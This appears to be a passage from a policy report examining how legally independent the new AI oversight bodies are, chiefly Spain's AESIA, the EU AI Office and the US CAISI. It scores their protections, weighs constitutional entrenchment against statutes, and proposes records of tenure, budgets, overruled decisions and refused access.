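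A regional-diffusion instrument is meant to isolate reforms that a country copied from its neighbours. It reduces the bias from a government's own motives, but not the bias from a shock that hits the whole region. The result also applies only to countries that reform because their neighbours do. These countries may be the least committed to the new law, so a law that has no effect there could still work under a government that wanted it.

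Event studies examine the period around a change. If judges were already becoming freer in the years before a reform, the law cannot explain the whole improvement. But an event study cannot separate the effects of a reform from those of a change of government in the same month. A short study period can also miss the effect of a guarantee that matters only in rare disputes. No president fired a Federal Reserve governor in the bank's first 111 years, so a study of its early years would have revealed little about whether protection from dismissal would hold.

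Survey experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher randomly chooses who reads about an attack. They can show that an attack changes voters' opinions, but not that governments act differently because they fear those voters. Researchers cannot assign strong statutes to some countries and weak ones to others.

Court rulings sometimes change the law without the legislature acting. Researchers could, for instance, compare how the Federal Reserve and other US commissions behave now that the Supreme Court has treated the Federal Reserve differently from the rest. Even this would be an imperfect experiment, because the president had asked for the ruling against the commissions and had begun dismissing their members more than a year before it.

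## What the evidence implies for AI oversight bodies

Since 2023 several governments have set up public bodies to test artificial intelligence (AI) systems or to enforce rules on the companies that build them. Most of these bodies had very little legal protection at the end of 2026, but because they are new, legislators can still choose how much to give them and whether to put it in a constitution.

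### Their position in law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI, regulates "high-risk" uses such as border control, and sets rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as chatbots. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose models with the help of its AI Office. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* places the Office within a Commission department and makes it subject to that department's annual management plan. The Office can investigate suspected breaches and help prepare decisions, but the Commission makes them.

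Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement* reported that officials drafting these rules had not yet decided how much autonomy the Office would have. The final version gives it no autonomy from its own department. But the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, so the Office is better protected from national ministers than from the politicians who run the Commission.

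Each EU country must also name at least one authority to approve the organisations that certify AI systems, and at least one "market surveillance authority" to check the systems themselves. Under *Article 70* of the Act, published by the European Commission, these authorities must act "independently, impartially and without bias" and have adequate resources. The clause leaves each country to decide who appoints their heads, how long the heads serve and who can dismiss them. The Act is stricter about certain high-risk systems for law enforcement, border control and the courts, whose supervisor must be a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence.

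Spain created a specialised agency, AESIA, in 2023. Its statute, published in the official gazette (BOE 2023), makes the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI the agency's chair. The board has nine members: the chair, the director, six ministry officials and one outside expert. The board appoints and dismisses the director on the chair's proposal, and the statute sets neither a fixed term nor grounds for dismissal. The statute provides for "technical independence" and full autonomy in the use of the agency's powers, but the director must follow guidelines from the ministry. A 2022 law authorised the agency, but these rules are in a royal decree, which the cabinet can amend without a vote in parliament.

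The other bodies are no better protected. The UK's AI Security Institute is a directorate of a government department, and ministers created it without an act of parliament. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. Neither was set up as an independent regulator, and both mainly test models.

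New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the attorney general can sue them. The governor chooses the head of the department with the state senate's consent, and voters elect the attorney general. Neither arrangement makes an enforcer independent of politics, but a governor who controlled the department would not automatically control the attorney general.

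### Two bodies scored

The table scores AESIA and the EU AI Office on six items. An item counts 1 if the law protects the body, 0.5 if it protects it partly, and 0 if it does not.

| Item | AESIA | Score | EU AI Office | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term for the head | None | 0 | None | 0 |
| Limits on removing the head | None; the chair proposes dismissal and the board decides | 0 | None in the founding decision | 0 |
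| Budget | Drafts its own, but two ministries examine it | 0.5 | Draws on an existing EU programme | 0 |
| Staffing | Chooses some staff, but a ministry approves its hiring plan | 0.5 | Staff redeployed within the department | 0 |
| Freedom from instructions | Promise of autonomy, but also ministry guidelines | 0.5 | Department's management plan applies | 0 |
| Access to information | Powers under the AI Act | 1 | Commission's powers under the AI Act | 1 |
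| **Average** | | **0.42** | | **0.17** |

AESIA's higher average comes entirely from partial protections. If the questions were yes-or-no, like those in the IMF's index for central banks, each body would earn one point out of six. That point is for access to information, and without it the AI Office would score zero. Hanretty and Koop might well treat such access as a power and leave it out of a measure of independence.

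AESIA's full mark for access also assumes that it becomes a market surveillance authority, as a government bill provides. The lower house of Spain's parliament sent the bill to committee in June 2026 (Congreso de los Diputados, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, 2026). The bill assigns AI in border control to the data protection authority and AI in the justice system to the council that governs the judiciary, because the AI Act requires supervisors in such fields to have a special independent status. AESIA gets most of the remaining fields. The government's reasoning therefore implies that AESIA does not have that status.

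Spanish law already contains a stronger model in the statute of the data protection authority. That statute, quoted in the authority's legal opinion on an earlier draft of the bill (AEPD, 2026), makes the authority fully independent of government and business. Its staff may not seek or accept instructions from anyone outside it.

### What is known about their conduct

Researchers have not measured the actual independence of any of these bodies as they have for central banks or courts. Low formal independence does not prove that politicians control them. In Denmark, for example, a ministry runs the elections, and the parties trust them. The evidence so far is a short record of events, most of which have more than one explanation.

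BOE's *Resolución de 12 de junio de 2024* (2024) records the appointment of AESIA's first director, Ignasi Belda. BOE's *Resolución de 24 de diciembre de 2025* (2026) reports that he left at his own request on 18 December 2025 and that the board unanimously chose Alberto Gago to replace him at the same meeting. Belda served for about a year and a half, a turnover rate of 0.66, which is more than three times the average for West European regulators. But one resignation is far too little to base a rate on, and he may have left for reasons unrelated to politics. The political vulnerability measure is also uninformative here, because Spain did not change government during his time in office. He did not leave before the end of a guaranteed term either, because the law gave him none.

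The evidence of a dispute over resources is better. The government assumed that its AI bill would cost nothing, partly because supervisors could ask AESIA for technical help. AEPD replied that this would breach the AI Act's requirement of adequate resources. It had estimated that under the first draft it would need about €3 million for a new AI unit with 31 posts and 7 support posts. A later draft gave it different duties, which it estimated would cost an extra €450,000. Agencies have an interest in larger budgets, but outsiders can compare these specific requests with what AEPD eventually receives.

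Delay was common elsewhere in the EU. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule one week before the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. The delays may have more to do with slow legislatures or disagreement over which ministry should be in charge than with any wish for weak supervision.

In the United States, CAISI's access to new models began with voluntary agreements. When it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered major models before and after release, as NIST announced at the time. In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). By then it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security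 Reviews* (2026).

Cybersecurity Dive quotes a statement by CAISI's director, Chris Fall, describing the centre's work as "independent, rigorous measurement science". Yet CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the centre renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit directives from the Secretary of Commerce. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a minister may decide which risks a laboratory tests for and still let the scientists report what they find.

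NIST's list of CAISI's work in 2026 includes an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. This is a weak test of CAISI's independence, because an American administration has little reason to suppress criticism of a Chinese product. A more useful test would be whether CAISI published a finding that the administration disliked, such as that a model it wanted to hold back was safe.

In June 2026 President Donald Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*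 (October 2026) argues that the result amounts to licensing in practice. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor may well treat a voluntary request as an order.

The government can reasonably argue for acting fast and keeping some test results secret, because a published weakness could help an attacker. But this argument does not explain why the testing procedure should also be secret. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether officials held a model back because of a technical finding or a political preference.

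### The case for entrenching early

Entrenchment would at least make these bodies harder to abolish. The EU AI Office rests mainly on a decision that the Commission can revise. AESIA's internal rules are set by decree, and CAISI depends on how a government department is organised. Even an ordinary statute would give most of them more protection than they have. A constitutional clause would also withstand a ruling like the one that ended the protection of US Federal Trade Commissioners.

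This protection holds against an ordinary majority, which is what most governments have, but a dominant party can overcome it, as Mexico's abolition of its autonomous bodies shows.

A more specific reason to act early is that governments use AI themselves. AESIA can issue binding reports on whether a public authority may go on using an AI system. Suppose a welfare ministry starts using software to detect benefit fraud, and the supervisor orders it to stop. In the first year, the order would embarrass the ministry. Ten years later, after the ministry has dismissed the staff who used to do the work, the same order might disrupt payments to millions of people. The minister would then gain far more from a compliant supervisor than in the first year. Governments that use AI for policing or surveillance might have an even stronger motive, because an independent supervisor could expose abuses that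 would lose them an election.

Legislators may therefore agree to strong protection for an oversight body now, because they give up little by doing so, whereas a later government would refuse. They also do not know which party will control the most powerful AI systems in ten years, so each party has some reason to restrain whoever does. This argument applies the insurance theory of independent courts to a new institution, and the evidence for that theory is mixed.

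If AI makes control of the supervisor extremely valuable, a determined government may interfere despite the supervisor's legal protections. Early entrenchment would work best when a government is only moderately tempted to interfere, such as when a ministry wants to save an expensive project. It would be much less effective against a leader who wants to use AI to stay in power, which is the danger its supporters usually have in mind.

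It is also unclear how much a constitution adds in countries that already respect their courts, since constitutional detail made little difference to judges' actual independence in long-standing OECD members. Such countries would probably also obey a good statute. But Poland shows that a country can quickly stop respecting its courts, and that an existing constitution may not prevent this.

### The case against

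Politicians who cannot repeal a guarantee can still choose the people it protects, as appointments at central banks and West European regulators suggest. For example, if Spain put the present rules of AESIA, its AI supervision agency, in its constitution, a secretary of state would have to chair a body that supervises the government's own use of AI. Giving the director a secure term as well would protect whomever that chair had proposed.

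This argument is strong against entrenching the wrong rules, but weaker against entrenching the rules on appointment and removal together, the only combination that Melton and Ginsburg found to make judges freer in practice. Legislators could, for example, require a parliamentary committee with an opposition majority to approve the director, and allow dismissal only for stated misconduct. However, if the parties never agree on a candidate, the post stays empty, which may also suit the government.

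Critics also fear that a constitution would make mistakes permanent. The clearest example is Thailand's election commission, where secure terms protected partisan commissioners. AI bodies have almost no record from which legislators could judge what they would be protecting. Legislators might also entrench conflicting aims. The European Commission told its AI Office to enforce the rules and to support the faster development and use of trustworthy AI. AESIA's statute likewise lists stimulating the AI market among its tasks. A body with both aims can be independent, but it may be lenient with an industry it is supposed to promote.

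The third objection is that technology will change faster than the mandate, and this has already started to happen. The Spanish cabinet approved AESIA's statute in August 2023, ten months before the EU adopted the AI Act that the agency was meant to enforce. In 2026 AEPD pointed out that the draft AI bill would punish companies for breaking a registration duty that the EU was considering abolishing. If ordinary legislation can go out of date in two years, a constitutional list of AI risks would be a poor idea.

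The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to supervise data protection, without describing any technology or setting out the authority's powers. The clause has not needed an update as smartphones, social media and AI have spread. A similar constitutional clause on AI supervision could protect the oversight body's independence and leave its tasks to ordinary law.

A data protection case also shows how much such a clause can achieve. Hungary ended its data protection supervisor's term more than two years early when it replaced his office with a new authority at the start of 2012. The EU's Court of Justice ruled this unlawful in *Commission v Hungary* (2014), by which time the new authority had been working for over two years. The ruling may deter other governments, but it came too late to keep the supervisor in his job.

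Leaving a supervisor's tasks to ordinary law also lets politicians control it by changing those tasks. A government that cannot dismiss the supervisor could still remove policing or defence from the supervisor's remit. Spain's bill would let the cabinet choose the supervisor for any new category of prohibited or high-risk system the EU adds, on a proposal from the secretary of state who chairs AESIA. Legislators could limit this control by letting an ordinary majority extend the mandate but requiring a larger one to narrow it. No study has tested such a rule, and lawyers would no doubt argue over whether a given change narrows the mandate or only clarifies it.

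### Statute first, with overlapping checks

Legislators could begin with a strong statute and consider a constitutional guarantee once they have seen how the body behaves. The evidence from older institutions suggests what the statute should contain:

- **Appointment and removal.** The government should need someone else's consent to choose the head, who should serve a single fixed term and be removable only for stated reasons, with an appeal to a court.
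- **Money and staff.** The body should send its budget request directly to parliament and control its own hiring, since audit offices often keep their heads but lose the means to work.
- **Instructions.** Ministers may set general policy in public, but may not tell the body how to decide a particular case.
- **Information.** Companies and ministries should have a legal duty to provide it, with penalties for refusal or delay.

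The statute needs to include all of these protections, or ministers will use whichever channel of influence it leaves open. Even then, Hanretty and Koop's results suggest that the statute would matter less than the country's rule of law.

Spain may end up with legal protection that is stronger than an ordinary statute but weaker than a constitutional guarantee. The version of its AI bill that AEPD examined was an ordinary law, but the one that reached parliament is an organic law, which needs an absolute majority of the lower house to pass or amend. A government with a secure majority can meet that requirement easily, though it is harder for a minority government. The requirement does not apply to the 2023 rules on AESIA's director, board and budget, because they are in the decree.

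A legislature might wait for two changes of government before entrenching the body, so that politicians on both sides have had the chance to interfere with it. But if the advocates of early entrenchment are right, governments will gain more each year from controlling the body, and the chance to agree on entrenchment may pass. This worry is plausible, though the research doesn't show how fast it would happen. The choice depends partly on which mistake would be easier to correct. Parliament can still strengthen a weak statute if the government has not yet captured the body, but it would struggle to undo a bad constitutional clause.

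Having several supervisors could reduce the damage if one of them fails. Research on elections offers some support for this, since courts and the media mattered most where the election commission was weak. Suppose three bodies can each stop a dangerous system, and each has a one-in-four chance of coming under political control. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three come under control is one in 64. If the same minister chooses all three heads, it could be close to one in four. Having several bodies therefore adds little protection unless different people appoint and fund them.

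*Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), a presentation by the Spanish prime minister's office, describes the government's plan as a network of existing supervisors. It lists the judicial council, the data protection authority, the central bank, the securities regulator and the insurance supervisor, with AESIA as "arbiter". The plan divides work among these bodies more than it duplicates it. If only the central bank checks AI in lending, no other body can step in when it fails, although political control of AESIA would at least not extend to lending. In New York, by contrast, the attorney general can sue a developer even if the governor's department would rather not.

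Making AESIA the arbiter creates a risk that a government could use its influence over AESIA to influence the other authorities. AEPD objected to being subject to AESIA's coordination for this reason. The draft already made some joint decisions non-binding on independent authorities, and AEPD wanted the same exception for AESIA's coordination measures. But some coordination is necessary, because a company cannot obey opposite orders from two supervisors, and Jove Villares (2025) identifies areas where the Spanish authorities' responsibilities are likely to overlap. A court would be a slower but safer arbiter than AESIA, which is chaired by a minister's deputy.

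### Where older institutions are a poor guide

Most research on independence is about influence from politicians, but AI companies may have as much influence over the bodies that supervise them. A central bank can collect its own statistics, and an auditor can usually demand files by law, but a body that tests models under a voluntary agreement depends on the company for access to the model. If it publishes a harsh report, the company may be slower to cooperate next time, so the testers have a reason to be tactful. A legal right of access removes part of this problem, but the body still needs people who understand the models, and many of them work for the companies.

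Public pay scales make this worse. AESIA's civil servants earn what general civil service rules allow, while AI companies can pay far more. Poland's audit office had trouble recruiting because of low pay, and an AI supervisor competes for scarcer skills. AESIA's statute, published in BOE, also allows it to accept sponsorship and donations from private companies, and the main article on funding does not exclude companies that the agency supervises. In a study of independence from ministers alone, such money would count as a gain, because it makes the agency less reliant on the state budget.

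AI oversight bodies may also have to keep more of their work secret than central banks and courts do. Anyone can see an interest rate decision, and courts publish most judgments, but an AI evaluation may contain trade secrets or instructions that would help someone build a weapon. If a body cannot publish its evaluations, it cannot easily show the public that it does good work, which makes it harder to earn the kind of reputation that protected some older agencies. Voters also cannot punish a government for overruling a report if they never hear about it.

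Political attention to AI could weaken or protect an oversight body's independence. Governments see leading AI companies as important to economic growth and national security, so they have strong reasons to interfere from the beginning, whereas a telecoms regulator could establish its habits in relative obscurity. But journalists and members of parliament are more likely to notice when a government dismisses an AI supervisor than when it dismisses a medicines regulator. This attention raises the expected penalty for interference only if the government's own supporters mind.

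The AI Office and CAISI also have no tradition of political restraint to protect them. An Australian minister who overruled the central bank, by contrast, would have to explain breaking with decades of it. Without such a tradition, the AI bodies are less likely to be freer in practice than on paper, as some older institutions are. Their first disputes will also be important, because officials and ministers will learn from them what they can get away with.

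### Records to keep from the start

Much of the uncertainty about older institutions exists because nobody recorded the relevant events at the time. Governments and researchers could avoid this with AI oversight bodies by recording four things from the first day.

| Record | Details needed | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure | Dates, legal term, stated reason for leaving, next job, length of any vacancy | An obedient head may stay for years |
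| Budget | Sum requested, sum granted, date of payment, changes at similar bodies | Most agencies ask for more than they need |
| Overruled decisions | The body's recommendation, the final decision, who changed it and why | A cautious body may recommend only what ministers want |
| Refused access | What the body asked for, from whom, the answer and the delay | A body that expects a refusal may stop asking |

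Each record makes another easier to interpret. If a director serves for ten years, is never overruled and never asks a ministry for an embarrassing file, the long tenure is probably a sign of deference. Long tenure is much better evidence of independence when the director has often annoyed ministers. The number of requests and recommendations therefore matters as well as the number of refusals, because two refusals out of 200 requests mean something quite different from two out of three.

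Access records should distinguish companies from government departments. A company's refusal may show that the oversight body lacks power or depends on the industry, while a ministry's refusal to open its own systems is closer to political interference. Where the AI Office recommends a fine and the Commission decides against it, the record should include both positions. Commissioners may have good legal reasons to disagree, so the number of disagreements alone would not prove improper pressure.

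An outside institution, such as a national auditor or a parliamentary committee, should also keep a copy of these records, since Poland's audit office described its own treatment as worse than outside investigators did. For secret evaluations, the oversight body could publish the number of requests, refusals and overruled recommendations each year and give the details to the parliamentary committee. It could publish the full records after a fixed period, once the tested models are obsolete.

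The entries for Spain could start with what is already public: Belda's 18 months as director, the reason he gave for leaving, if any, and the sums the data protection authority requested for its new duties. Those for CAISI could start with the original company agreements and the changes the Commerce Secretary directed. These entries would reveal little by themselves, but researchers will need to know what was normal before if a government later dismisses a director or cuts a budget.
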